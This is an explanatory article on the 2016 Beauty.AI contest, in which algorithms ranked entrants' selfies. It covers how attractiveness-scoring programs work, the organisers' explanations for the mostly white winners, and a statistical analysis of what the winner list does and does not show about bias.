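# The Beauty.AI pageant and the problem of teaching machines to judge beauty

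## How a computer program comes to score a face

Beauty.AI was an online beauty contest in which computer programs ranked entrants from their selfies, instead of human judges. Youth Laboratories, a small company that makes software for tracking signs of ageing, organised it and announced two sets of winners in 2016. Nearly all of the 44 people on the second list were light-skinned, and The Guardian's *A beauty contest was judged by AI* (2016) reported that this dismayed the organisers and renewed a debate about bias in algorithms. The meaning of this result depends on how the programs turned photographs into scores, which can be done in more than one way.

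### From a photograph to a list of numbers

A digital photograph is a grid of points called pixels, each stored as three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. In a selfie, many pixels show a wall, a shirt or somebody else's shoulder, so the software first has to find the face and cut it out.

A separate program, the face detector, finds the face in the picture. One common detector is MTCNN, a neural network that draws a box round each face it finds. The pipeline in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) keeps the largest face in the picture with a margin of 20 pixels, resizes it to 256 pixels and trims it to a square of 224 by 224. Hamel and Busch (2025), in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, also used MTCNN, but made the face image square by adding black borders, because stretching it would have changed the face's proportions.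 They left out 2,015 of the 86,744 pictures in one collection because MTCNN found no face in them. In a contest, an entrant whose face the detector missed would be excluded before any judge scored the picture.

Organisers can make the job easier by controlling the pictures. Alex Zhavoronkov, one of the people behind the contest, explained in NHPR's *Will We Win the First Beauty Contest with Robot Judges?* that training needs a very large collection of standardised data. Beauty.AI therefore collected selfies through its own app. According to BigDATAwire's *Beauty Contest Features Algorithmic Judges* (2015), the contest banned glasses and asked women not to wear make-up and men to shave, since facial hair can interfere with the algorithms.

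A square of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. The software then puts these on a common scale. Hamel and Busch subtracted an average from each colour value and divided the result by a spread, so that a red value of 200 out of 255 becomes about 1.3. The averages and spreads come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, and are the same for every picture, so a darker cheek still has lower numbers than a lighter one after scaling. A program with no variable for skin colour therefore still takes it in through the pixels of the face, mixed up with the lighting and the camera.

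An older method reduces the face much further, to a short list of measurements that the programmer chooses. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018) introduced a collection of rated faces in *SCUT-FBP5500*. They marked 86 points on each face and tried predicting beauty from 18 ratios. They also tried deep neural networks, which take in the pixels and learn during training which patterns to use. Across the whole collection, the best predictions from the ratios had a correlation of about 0.67 with human ratings, and those from the deepest network about 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the deep network's scores are harder to explain, because it has no short list of ratios in which a programmer can look up what raised a score.

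### Learning from labelled examples

The program has to learn how ratios or pixels relate to a beauty score from examples that already have answers attached, a method called supervised learning. *You've got to be carefully taught* (2016), a comment on the contest from the statistics blog StatsChat, explains that the algorithm gets many measurements and a set of "correctly" classified examples, and looks for the best way to get from one to the other. The quotation marks around "correctly" are StatsChat's, and they fit because the "correct" answer for a face is an opinion that somebody gave, not a matter of fact like whether a photograph shows a cat.

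For the SCUT-FBP5500 collection, 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27 scored each face from 1 to 5 on a website. About a tenth of the faces appeared twice as a check, and volunteers whose two sets of scores matched poorly had to rate the faces again. Liang and colleagues then averaged the 60 scores for each face and treated the result as the "ground-truth".

The 60 volunteers are the *rater pool*, the people whose ratings become the labels that a model trains on. The average of all the ratings for one picture is its *mean rating*, the usual target of training. The 5,500 pictures and their ratings form a *reference set*, the collection that a model learns from or uses for comparison. Another reference set, MEBeauty, has 2,550 faces, each rated from 1 to 10 by about 300 people. A mean rating hides disagreement. If everybody gives one face a 3, and half the raters give another face a 1 while the other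 half give it a 5, both faces have a mean of 3, and a model trained only on the means cannot tell the two cases apart.

The network contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, it computes a score for a picture, and the software compares that score with the mean rating and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the network gives 2.9 and the mean rating is 3.4, the error is 0.5. Programmers usually square the error, so that one large error counts more than several small ones that add up to the same total. The software repeats this process for thousands of pictures, going through the whole set many times.

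Researchers usually adapt a network that has already been trained on other images. Hamel and Busch took ResNet-152, which had been trained to recognise the contents of ordinary photographs, and replaced its last layer with one that produces a single number. They trained only that layer at first, then some of the earlier layers too. The predictor in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) began as DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. It was trained at the same time on both SCUT-FBP5500, whose faces are scored out of five, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with a yes-or-no label for "attractive". It has a separate output for each set because the ratings take different forms.

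Researchers keep some pictures out of training so that they can test the model on them. Hamel and Busch trained on two-thirds of each set, used two-ninths to monitor the training and kept one-ninth for the final test. This kind of test measures how closely the model's scores match the average ratings from the same pool of raters for new faces in the same collection. A good result does not show whether people outside that pool would agree with the scores.

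### Three kinds of score

An *attractiveness score* is a program's numerical estimate of how good-looking people would judge the person in a picture to be. Programs that journalists call beauty judges produce their numbers in three ways, only one of which directly tries to estimate people's judgments.

A trait detector measures one visible feature. Quartz's *When artificial intelligence judges a beauty contest, white people win* explains that developers build a wrinkle detector by showing a network thousands or millions of photographs of people with and without wrinkles until it can find wrinkles in new pictures. The photographs are labeled for wrinkles, not beauty. Some detectors need almost no training. Digital Trends (2016) quotes a description of the contest's pimple judge as "advanced blob detection", which means a search for small patches that differ from the skin around them. AntiAgeist,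 another of the judges, is also a trait detector, although its trait is less tangible. According to Runway Live's *New robot AntiAgeist to help judge Beauty.AI 2.0* (2016), it compared an entrant's real age with the age that neural networks predicted from the picture.

Each of these traits is a *proxy measure*, something measurable that stands in for beauty. The golden ratio, a proportion of about 1.618 to 1, is another. The University of Virginia's *Is Beauty in the Eye of the Biased Machine?* describes a machine learning project in which students explored the ratio because people have used it to define beauty standards. The designer supplies the step from "few wrinkles" to "beautiful," which appears nowhere in a wrinkle detector's training data.

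A rating model learns from people's judgements of attractiveness, as described above, and its output is an attractiveness score in the strict sense. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* uses three such models, one each for SCUT-FBP5500, MEBeauty and CelebA, and keeps their results separate because the raters came from different populations.

A similarity measure compares the entrant with faces chosen in advance. The contest's judge of this kind was MADIS. Business Insider India's *Here are the winners of the first beauty contest judged by AI* (2016) explains that one part of it compared each entrant with an average of actors and models from the same demographic group, and another part with the distinctive traits of those people. CEW's *Are you ready to let a robot judge your looks?*, a trade report of a talk by the organiser Anastasia Georgievskaya, describes an "ideal beauty"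 made by averaging the faces of 905 models and actors. In its simplest form, such a program describes every face by the same list of measurements, averages the lists of the chosen faces, and computes how far the entrant lies from that average. A person whom most people find striking could therefore score badly for being unusual. Nobody rates faces for the program, but the agents and casting directors who hired those models and actors in effect did the raters' work without knowing it.

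News reports did not clearly separate these designs. The Next Web (2016) lists the judges as four trait detectors (for wrinkles, pimples and pigmentation, symmetry, and apparent age) and one similarity measure, MADIS. The Guardian, however, wrote that the project used large sets of photographs to build "an algorithm that assessed beauty", which sounds like a rating model. CEW is a little less clear, reporting that Youth Laboratories trained computers to judge "age and attractiveness" from a database of millions of faces without explaining who had labelled the attractiveness. The difference matters when diagnosing errors, because prejudiced raters can distort a rating model but not a wrinkle detector trained without beauty ratings. That detector could still go wrong if, for instance, its example photographs showed too few wrinkles on dark skin.

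### From one selfie to a place in a ranking

Suppose that a woman of 34 sends in a selfie. The table gives invented outputs for four programs.

| Program | What it learned from or compares with | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrinkle detector | Photographs with and without wrinkles | 4% | Share of the face that wrinkles cover |
| Apparent-age detector | Photographs of people of known age | 31 | She looks three years younger than she is |
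| Rating model | Faces with mean ratings from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | The rater pool would probably give her about 3.4 on average |
| Similarity measure | The average of chosen actors and models | 0.62 | Her distance from that average, where 0 is identical |

Adding these numbers up makes no sense because they have different units, and a low number is good in some rows and bad in others. One remedy is to replace each output with the entrant's percentile among the other entrants. If she has fewer wrinkles than 81% of her group, her wrinkle score is 81.

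If her positions are 81 for wrinkles, 60 for predicted rating and 45 for similarity, and a rival's are 50, 55 and 78, their plain averages are 62 and 61, so she wins. If the organisers count similarity twice, her average drops to about 58, the rival's rises to about 65, and the rival wins. The weighting, which a person has to choose, changes the winner even though the photographs and programs stay the same.

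Her position also depends on whom she is compared with. The organisers' launch release, *Beauty.AI Announces the First International Beauty Contest* (2015), promised to rank people within their age group, race and gender. The same skin might earn her a 55 if she were compared with women in their twenties instead of their thirties. *Second Beauty Contest, Where Humans Are Judged by Robots Beauty.AI 2.0 Launches* (2016) announced that earlier participants would automatically enter the second contest and be ranked "in the context of new entrants". A person could therefore rise or fall in the ranking without sending a new picture.

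### Skin tone, race, ethnicity and nationality

In the first contest, MADIS scored people by their similarity to models "within their racial group", according to *Beauty.AI 1.0 Announces the First Humans Judged by a Robot Jury* (2016). A person or a program must therefore have decided which group each entrant belonged to. That decision is harder than it looks, because people tend to use the same words for four different variables.

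Skin tone is a physical trait that an instrument can measure on a continuous scale, although in a photograph it also depends on the light and the camera. Researchers often sort it into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Race is a social classification, and its boundaries differ between countries and periods. Ethnicity refers to shared ancestry, language or culture. Nationality is a legal tie to a state, and citizens of the same state can differ widely in skin tone, as Brazilians do.

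Reference sets classify faces by race or ethnicity in incompatible ways. SCUT-FBP5500 has two groups, Asian and Caucasian. MEBeauty has six. FairFace, a large collection of faces without beauty ratings, has seven: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. "Indian" here means a racial group, not a nationality. Hamel and Busch call these seven groups racial in one place and ethnic in another. The World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018) is about Joy Buolamwini's tests of commercial facial-analysis programs. She sorted faces by skin type instead, so her results cannot simply be treated as results about race.

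Comparing scores by race and comparing them by skin tone can give different results. In an invented example, a program scores two racial groups, each half lighter-skinned and half darker-skinned. It gives the lighter half of each group 3.5 on average and the darker half 3.1. Both groups average 3.3, so comparing races shows no gap, while comparing skin tones shows a gap of 0.4. Unequal treatment by skin tone, within racial groups as well as between them, is called *colourism*, and a comparison of racial averages can miss it completely. Conversely, a program that responds to the shape of the nose might score two racial groups differently but treat light and dark members of each group alike.

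Reports of the contest switched between these variables from one sentence to the next. Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016) sorted the winners into white and Asian and counted those with visibly dark skin, but it sorted the entrants into white Europeans, people from India and people from the African continent. Dividing one set of counts by the other would not give a success rate, because a winner from India might appear in the first set as Asian, as dark-skinned or as both, and a white South African would count among the entrants from Africa.

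## The two Beauty.AI contests, their judges and their winners

The 44 winners at the centre of the dispute came from the second Beauty.AI contest, although many reports called it the first. The Next Web's *The first AI-judged beauty contest taught us one thing* (2016) described it as the first international contest with an all-AI jury, and a Business Insider India headline had made the same mistake two weeks earlier. Riley's *An AI Beauty Contest Proves More Racist Than Human One* correctly called it the company's second. Ten other people had won the first contest that February. By the time reporters looked at the winners' skin colour, the organisers had already run one full contest, enlarged the jury and entered the earlier participants again.

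### The organisers and their aims

Youth Laboratories had six people, according to Business Insider India, and Motherboard placed it in Russia and Hong Kong. Alexey Shevtsov was its chief executive, Konstantin Kiselev led the programming and later became chief technology officer, and Anastasia Georgievskaya managed the contest. Alex Zhavoronkov, who often spoke for the project, also ran Insilico Medicine, a Baltimore company that applies deep learning to drug discovery and research on ageing. The organisers described him in press releases as a consultant in November 2015, an adviser in February 2016 and Youth Laboratories' chief science officer by September.

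Cosmetics Business' *The first international beauty contest judged by robots* (2016) credited the contest to a different company, Wayco International of Hong Kong. Later that year, Cosmetics Business described Wayco as a partner in both contests and the distributor of RYNKL, Youth Laboratories' wrinkle-tracking app. The later description is probably right, since it agrees with the organisers' releases.

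Microsoft and Nvidia were the best-known partners. In *Beauty.AI Announces the First International Beauty Contest*, the organisers describe their role as providing computers for testing the algorithms, not designing the judges. Imagene Labs, a Singapore company that sells genetic tests with lifestyle advice, and the Norwegian clinic network Klinikk Oslo also supported the second contest. Youth Laboratories' *Insilico Medicine enrolls a new algorithm evaluating perception of human age* (2016) lists the accounting firm Ernst & Young and the cosmetics company Faberlic among the sponsors as well.

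The organisers were mainly interested in ageing. Georgievskaya explained in Youth Laboratories' *Beauty.AI 3.0 Postponed Due to Ethical Concerns* (2016) that the team wanted to extend human life and keep people youthful for longer. But many people seemed to care more about their looks than about the diseases of old age, so the team chose beauty "to get a mass market appeal".

Zhavoronkov also hoped to use the contest to launch apps that would let people track changes in their appearance while using anti-ageing products, Bustle reported. The first of these was RYNKL. *Artificial Intelligence is fuelling disruptive innovation in the personal care industry* (Utroske, 2016) quotes the app's Kickstarter page, where Youth Laboratories gave its goal as becoming "the largest facial skin analytics company". By August 2016 the company had licensed RYNKL to some plastic surgery providers.

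Both the research and the apps needed photographs. People entered the first contest by signing in with a Facebook or Gmail account and giving their age, height, weight and ethnicity. Zhavoronkov told NHPR that the contest had collected a very large number of faces linked to such measurements and to a "social profile". In *Second Beauty Contest, Where Humans Are Judged by Robots Beauty.AI 2.0 Launches*, the organisers then invited outside developers to test their programs on the data from both contests. Whoever won, this collection would be useful to a company that hoped to estimate age and health from faces.

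It is less clear how seriously the organisers meant the rankings. At the launch, Zhavoronkov argued that "there needs to be a robot to provide an impartial opinion" because people are generally biased. After the second contest, Georgievskaya wrote that the team had not expected anyone to take the results seriously and had made clear that it disagreed with them. But the organisers had promised impartiality when they invited people to enter, so it is hard to blame entrants or reporters for believing them.

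### The first contest, November 2015 to February 2016

The Android app came out on 19 November 2015, and iPhone users could enter from 17 December, according to Youth Laboratories' *The First Beauty Contest Judged by an Artificial Intelligence Jury Gathers Pace* (2015). Entries closed on 15 January 2016. The contest was also a competition for programs that could serve as judges, and developers had five more days to submit their algorithms.

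The organisers had promised the winners for 28 January but announced them on 6 February. *Beauty.AI 1.0 Announces the First Humans Judged by a Robot Jury* reports over 5,000 participants and three judges. The judges were MADIS, the similarity judge; RYNKL, which scored wrinkles within an age group; and a program that looked for features in common with famous actors. The release names ten winners but omits their ages, countries and categories, which makes them hard to compare with the 44 later winners. Some age groups over 50 had too few qualified entries.

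### The second contest, April to August 2016

The organisers opened the second contest on 29 April and set 1 August as "Robot Judgment Day". Entrants had until 19 July to send in a series of pictures. The bans on glasses, make-up and beards remained, and according to TechSpot, hats were banned too. Winners in the 20 to 29 and the 60-plus age groups would get $1,500, and the teams behind three algorithms would get $1,000 each. Sponsors added other prizes.

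The organisers may not have enforced the rules strictly. An anonymous commenter on Boing Boing's *Sampling bias* (2016) wrote that, in the winners' pictures, three of the men had beards and quite a few of the women wore make-up. If so, the judges did not compare the entrants on equal terms, since make-up can cover the spots that a pimple detector is meant to find.

The jury now had five members. RYNKL and MADIS remained, and the new judges were Symmetry Master, AntiAgeist and PIMPL, which looked for pimples and pigmentation. The organisers had invited teams from all over the world, but at least two of the five judges came from companies connected to the organisers. RYNKL was Youth Laboratories' product, and Zhavoronkov's company, Insilico Medicine, supplied AntiAgeist.

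Business Insider India published the winners by age and sex on 26 August, listing five women aged 18 to 29. TechSpot describes five male and five female winners from five age categories. If that means five of each sex in every category, there should have been 50 winners instead of 44. A shortage of qualified older entrants, as in the first contest, would explain the six missing places, but this is a guess.

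At the first launch, the organisers had promised to rank people within their race, but none of these categories was racial, and race played a part only in how MADIS worked. If they had named winners for each race in the second contest, the list would have been nearly all white only if other groups had hardly any qualified entries.

Reporters agreed that there were 44 winners but disagreed about their ethnicity. Motherboard counted six Asian winners and called the rest white, but also said that one finalist had visibly dark skin, without saying which group that person belonged to. Quartz counted 36 white winners, which leaves eight others. The Next Web described one winner as black and a handful as Asian. Fox News placed the one dark-skinned winner in the women's group aged 40 to 49. The reporters were probably judging from the pictures. The organisers may have had better information, because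 they had asked at least the first round of entrants for their ethnicity.

### How many people entered

Most reports say that about 6,000 people entered the second contest. One of them, Digital Trends' *How a beauty contest judged by robots* (2016), adds that the entries came from 119 countries. Some accounts give a figure of more than 60,000, which they attribute to the Indian newspaper Mint.

| Number | Source | What the source counts |
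|---|---|---|
| More than 3,000 | Riley | Contestants whom the judges scored |
| About 6,000 or more | Youth Laboratories, Business Insider India, Digital Trends, The Next Web, Fox News | People evaluated, selfies, entries or applicants |
| 12,000 | CEW | Volunteers who sent in a photograph |
| More than 60,000 | Mint, according to later accounts | Entries |
| 600,000 or more | Motherboard, Quartz, TechSpot | Entrants or entries |

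The figure of 6,000 has the best support. Youth Laboratories gave it in its own release of 17 September, when the larger number was already in the news, and a company looking for sponsors had no obvious reason to understate its audience a hundredfold. It also fits the first contest, which had just over 5,000 participants. But "over 6,000 humans evaluated" may leave out some entrants, because some photographs never reached the judges. Entrants could also send several pictures each, though 6,000 people would have had to send about a hundred each to reach 600,000.

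The 12,000 in CEW's report comes from a talk Georgievskaya gave in London on 5 April, probably in 2017. CEW does not explain the figure. It may be a total for both contests, since the minimums of 5,000 and 6,000 add up to 11,000, but that total would count the first contest's participants twice if the 6,000 included them.

Whether there were 600,000 entrants or 6,000 matters for the smallest groups. Motherboard reported that 7% of entrants, or 40,000 people, came from India and 1%, or 9,000 people, came from the African continent. The African figures don't quite match, because 9,000 is 1.5% of 600,000. If there were 6,000 entrants, the same percentages give about 420 people from India and 60 from Africa, whom the organisers then divided by age and sex.

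There is less doubt about the number of judges. The organisers and most reporters counted five, but Motherboard wrote of three algorithms, for symmetry, wrinkles and apparent age. The first contest did have three judges, but not the three Motherboard lists. Counting the two parts of MADIS separately would give six.

The sources also disagree about whether the judges scored skin colour. For the first contest, the organisers listed it at the launch among the features the robots would evaluate, and Cosmetics Business repeated this in January 2016 and added ethnicity. Writing about the second contest, Motherboard stated that the algorithms did not evaluate skin colour, while Quartz listed race among the things they looked at.

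The descriptions of the five judges partly explain this. Race and skin colour could affect the result even though no judge had the stated task of ranking people by how light their skin was. MADIS used race to choose the models for its comparison, and PIMPL measured pigmentation, which in skin care usually means dark spots and uneven tone. It is unclear how PIMPL scored an evenly dark face.

### Complaints and explanations

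The first complaints came from contestants and were about the winners' looks, not race. One contestant claimed that more attractive people could be found by walking through a shopping mall. Zhavoronkov told Business Insider India that the outcome was good overall, but admitted that he would have chosen differently from some of the programs.

Motherboard's article on the white winners appeared on 5 September, and The Guardian's followed on 8 September. Youth Laboratories credited the Guardian reporter, Sam Levin, with raising the issue. The story spread quickly, and the company said it received hundreds of critical emails, as well as warning letters from partners. Some of the letters came from companies that people had linked to the contest by mistake.

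The organisers' best-known explanation was that the programs had learned from too few dark faces. Kiselev told Motherboard that the database for estimating wrinkles contained many more white people than, for example, Indian people, and that "it's possible that our algorithm was biased". Zhavoronkov wrote that colour matters in machine vision and that some groups had too few samples to train a neural network properly. The organisers knew the problem from Aging.AI, a project for predicting age, in which a shortage of older people in the training data had led to poor predictions. The researchers had to leave the oldest people out of their experiments.

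Kiselev also pointed to the entrants, 75% of whom were white Europeans. He suggested that few people in India and Africa may have heard of the contest and that "PR was the issue". Georgievskaya went further and told Cosmetics Business that the low number of entries from some ethnic groups was the main reason for the mostly European list. This explanation would hold even if every judge had scored every face fairly, in which case the remedy would be better publicity rather than retraining.

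Zhavoronkov added that the algorithms sometimes discarded selfies of dark-skinned people if the light was too dim. This is the most troubling explanation, because it means some people were eliminated before any judge scored them. Motherboard does not report how often this happened.

These accounts are plausible, but the organisers did not back them with a breakdown of the training pictures or average scores for each group. Descriptions of the training data also differ. Motherboard reported that all the algorithms had learned from open databases that researchers share, Kiselev spoke of "our database", and the September release mentions large sets of selfies. Perhaps different judges used different collections, but then we cannot tell from these statements which gaps each judge's training data had.

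The organisers also did not keep to one position. In the September release, Kiselev called the claims of discrimination "not justified", though he granted that they had drawn attention to a major problem in machine learning. Shevtsov insisted that the company had not discriminated against anyone and had taken every precaution. He cited as evidence the partnership with Imagene Labs, which he described as a leader in facial analysis of Asian populations. That partnership could at best have helped with Asian faces and did nothing for entrants from Africa.

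Many reporters compared the contest with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had begun to post racist messages within a day of its release earlier in 2016. The comparison is loose, because Tay picked up its language from people who talked to it in public, whereas the beauty judges produced their results without being provoked. Riley's comparison with human pageants is more useful. Only eight black women had won Miss America in nearly a hundred years, so human judges had also chosen mostly white winners.

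Sorelle Friedler, a computer science professor at Haverford College, said there are ways to reduce such bias, such as checking the input data more closely, according to a Fox News summary that did not name Friedler. That shifts some of the responsibility back to the organisers, who had talked about missing data almost as if it were beyond their control. A team that knows its wrinkle database contains few Indian faces can test the detector on Indian faces before it judges anyone, or restrict the contest to people for whom the detector works.

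Several Boing Boing readers argued that the mix of winners roughly matched the mix of entrants, so there was no story. Others replied that the problem was the data and the false authority of a computer's verdict, regardless of the proportions.

### Diversity.AI and the contest that did not return

In August and early September the organisers were still planning a third contest for October, and Zhavoronkov promised, according to TechSpot, "We will try to correct it." On 17 September they postponed the contest and announced that the scientists involved would first form a task force to write guidelines against algorithmic discrimination by race, gender, age and disability. The release included no new date.

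The task force became Diversity.AI, which described its purpose as finding and managing bias in AI systems. For *Evaluating Race and Sex Diversity in the World's Largest Companies* (Chekanov, Mamoshina and colleagues, 2017), its members collected 7,207 photographs of executives and directors from 484 of the world's largest companies and used neural networks to estimate each person's age, sex and race. By these estimates, 21.2% of the leaders were women; 79.7% were white, 16.7% Asian and 3.6% black.

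The study shows that the group struggled to leave its old approach behind. Its members proposed to remove "the human factor" and provide unbiased reports, which is close to what Beauty.AI had promised its entrants. Yet the program that estimated sex was right only about 75.5% of the time on these photographs, compared with 86.8% in its developers' own tests. It estimated that 42% of eBay's leaders were women, when the real share was 25%. eBay comes from a list of the highest estimates, where overestimates tend to appear, but an error of that size would mislead anybody who used the number to judge the company. The race program had to classify everyone as Asian, Black or White, including executives from India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Chekanov and colleagues acknowledged many limitations and made no claims about individual companies.

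Wired UK later reported that Beauty.AI was back for a third contest, with a promise not to be racist this time. There is no good evidence that a jury ever judged it. Later accounts of the project describe only the 2016 winners, although the organisers had at various times promised a contest every three, four or six months.

In 2023 Georgievskaya co-wrote a review of bias in AI for cosmetic skincare. It briefly mentions Beauty.AI as a case that raised a serious issue, and wrongly describes it as a contest among women. The review explains bias much more broadly than the organisers did in 2016. It still includes the shortage of dark-skinned people in the data, but adds cameras that alter dark and light skin differently, labels that depend on the labeller's culture, and the choice of what a program should count as beautiful. According to the review, international standards of beauty can lead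 to discrimination when they ignore features that other cultures value. The standards it lists include youthfulness, symmetry and clear skin, all of which the Beauty.AI jury had rewarded.

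## What the list of winners does and does not prove

Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, but so were most of the entrants. The list of winners therefore shows that the outcome was lopsided, but it is weak evidence that the programs gave dark-skinned people lower scores. The Guardian made that stronger claim when it wrote that the input data had led the judges to treat light skin as a sign of beauty, and it may be right.

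### How many white winners to expect

Kiselev told Motherboard that 75% of the entrants were white Europeans. If nothing connected with race had affected the judging, the expected number of white winners would have been 33 out of 44. Motherboard counted six Asian winners and one with dark skin, which leaves 37 white winners, or 38 if the dark-skinned winner was also one of the six. The dispute is therefore about the four or five white winners that the mix of entrants doesn't account for.

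Chance alone could produce an excess of that size. Neutral judging would be like drawing 44 names from a hat in which three-quarters of the names belong to white people. The probability of exactly *k* white winners is C(44, *k*) × 0.75^*k* × 0.25^(44−*k*), where C(44, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 44. Adding up the probabilities from 37 to 44 gives the chance of a list at least this white if 37 winners were white, which is 0.11, or about one in nine. If 38 were white, the chance is 0.05, or about one in nineteen. Including lists with an equally large shortfall of white winners roughly doubles these probabilities.

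The 75% is itself uncertain. Motherboard's phrase is "European and white", which might leave out white Americans, and Digital Trends names the United States among the five most common countries of entry. A change of five percentage points makes a large difference:

| White share of entrants | Expected white winners | Chance of 37 or more | Chance of 38 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30.8 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
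| 75% | 33.0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 35.2 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

If the white share was 84%, then 37 white winners is just what neutral judging would give on average.

Treating the entrants as a single pool is also a simplification. Mic's *These are the most beautiful people, according to a computer algorithm* reports that the organisers picked winners separately by age and sex. To use invented shares, suppose that half the entrants were in the youngest of the five age groups, and that 40% of those were non-white, compared with 10% of the older entrants. The overall non-white share is still 25%. But if each age group supplies a fifth of the winners, neutral judging gives about seven non-white winners instead of eleven, and the excess of white winners disappears. Mic asked Beauty.AI for the entrants' demographics but had received no answer when it published its article.

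How one person is classified can also decide whether a list passes a formal test. *FA*IR* (2017) describes an algorithm that makes rankings pass such a test. The test sets a minimum number of protected-group members from the top of the list down to each position, based on an expected proportion and a significance level. With an expected proportion of 25% and a significance level of 10%, a list of 44 winners passes at the last position if seven are non-white and fails if six are.

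The total number of entrants hardly affects these probabilities, which matters because published accounts of the contest contain many errors. Motherboard's number of African entrants did not match its own percentage. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), a paper on automated beauty contests, gives the number of entrants as "7'0000", which could mean 7,000 or 70,000. The Guardian wrote of large groups from India and Africa, although its own total implies only about 60 Africans. Motherboard also presented its 49,000 Indians and Africans as people the algorithms had found not to be beautiful, but by the same reasoning the algorithms had also rejected almost 450,000 white Europeans.

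### The count of dark-skinned winners

The same calculation for dark-skinned winners requires the share of dark-skinned entrants, which nobody reported. The closest substitute is the 7% of entrants from India plus the 1% from Africa. If 8% of entrants were dark-skinned, neutral judging would give 3.5 dark-skinned winners on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

This figure is rougher than the one for white winners because it infers skin tone from geography. Some Indians have light skin, some Africans are white, and the 8% leaves out every dark-skinned entrant from the United States, Brazil or Europe. Reporters also judged the winners' skin tone from photographs. If 4% of entrants had dark skin, neutral judging would produce at most one dark-skinned winner 47% of the time, but if 12% did, that would happen less than 3% of the time. The count of dark-skinned winners is therefore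 compatible with either neutral judging or serious bias, depending on the share of entrants who had dark skin, which is unknown.

The list is almost useless as evidence of bias against entrants from Africa, taken alone. With 1% of the entrants, Africa would be expected to have 0.44 winners, so a neutral contest would produce no winner from Africa 64% of the time.

### Why the list does not clear the algorithms

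Chance could explain the result, but that does not show the judging was neutral. There were seven non-white winners and 37 white ones, a ratio of 0.19. Among the entrants the ratio was 25 to 75, or 0.33. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.57, so the best single estimate is that a non-white entrant had a little over half the odds of winning that a white entrant had. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter to about one and a quarter, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage to a slight advantage.

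Forty-four winners are too few to reveal even a large bias reliably. Suppose the contest cut non-white entrants' odds of winning to 0.57 times what they would have been without bias. The result would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if five or fewer winners were non-white, which would happen just 28% of the time.

The actual list, with seven non-white winners, is about three times as likely if non-white entrants' odds were 0.57 as it is if the judging was neutral. This is mild evidence of a disadvantage, and the factor of three overstates it because 0.57 is the value that fits the list best.

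The EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, gave employers a rule of thumb for checking hiring tests. A selection rate for one group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A beauty contest is not a job, so the rule is useful here only as a yardstick. The contest's ratio of 0.57 would fail, but a neutral contest with these entrants would also fail about 31% of the time, and the EEOC cautions against relying on small numbers. The guideline's future is also doubtful, because the Justice Department has concluded that it is unconstitutional on the grounds that it pressured employers into racial discrimination, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw it has gone to the White House.

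### Small gaps at the top of a ranking

A small bias is enough to produce a ratio of 0.57. Suppose every entrant gets one total score, the 44 highest scores win regardless of age or sex, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation. The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of their group's average. Under these assumptions, a non-white average 0.2 standard deviations below the white average would produce a ratio of about 0.57.

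Choosing 44 winners from 6,000 entrants means taking the top 0.73%. The cut-off then lies 2.40 standard deviations above the white average and 2.60 above the non-white average. About 0.82% of white entrants and 0.47% of non-white entrants score above it, so a non-white entrant has 0.57 times a white entrant's chance of winning. With 4,500 white and 1,500 non-white entrants, that gives about 37 white winners and seven non-white winners, which matches the list.

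This gap would be hard to notice in everyday comparisons. A randomly chosen non-white entrant would still outscore a randomly chosen white one 44% of the time, and the group difference would account for less than 1% of the variation in scores. But the bell curve thins out increasingly fast towards its end, so a small shift removes a large share of the people beyond a high cut-off. With 600,000 entrants, the same gap would reduce the ratio to about 0.44.

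*Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) describes the same effect for job applicants. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the lower-scoring group's selection rate is 0.84 times the higher-scoring group's when an employer takes half of the higher-scoring group, and 0.69 times when it takes 10%. At 1%, the ratio is 0.60 in their table, or 0.58 without rounding. A scoring program that seems to treat groups nearly equally when it sorts people into a better and a worse half can therefore produce a very uneven list of winners.

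Groups with equal average scores can still have unequal chances of winning. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) finds that when groups' scores differ in spread, selection without regard to group can strongly favour one of them if few people are selected. In the contest, if white and non-white entrants had the same average score but non-white scores had a 10% smaller spread, a non-white entrant's chance of winning would be about 47% of a white entrant's.

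This complicates the organisers' explanation that the programs were trained on too few dark faces. A program trained on few pictures of a group might give its members scores near the average, which would keep them out of the top 44. But it might also make larger random errors on their faces, which would spread their scores out and put more of them at the top. A shortage of training pictures makes errors more likely, but it does not by itself determine whether those errors help or hurt a group's chances of winning.

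### Where a gap could have entered

A shortfall among the winners can begin at any of four stages, and each needs its own test.

| Stage | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Few people in a group hear of the contest | Compare winners with entrants within each category of age and sex |
| Rejection of photographs | The software fails on dark skin in dim light | Compare rejection rates by skin tone under the same lighting |
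| Each judge's score | The program misreads a trait, or compares a face with unsuitable models | Compare its scores with careful measurements of the same trait, by skin tone |
| Combination | The weights favour the judge with the largest gap | Recalculate the winners with other weights, and without each judge in turn |

In Cosmetics Business' *‘Racist’ result of robot-judged Beauty.AI contest causes uproar*, Georgievskaya attributes the result to the first stage, entry, because too few people from some ethnic groups entered. The mix of entrants predicts 33 white winners, so this explanation does not account for the other four or five. If entry were the only cause, entrants in the same category should have had equal chances of winning whatever their skin tone.

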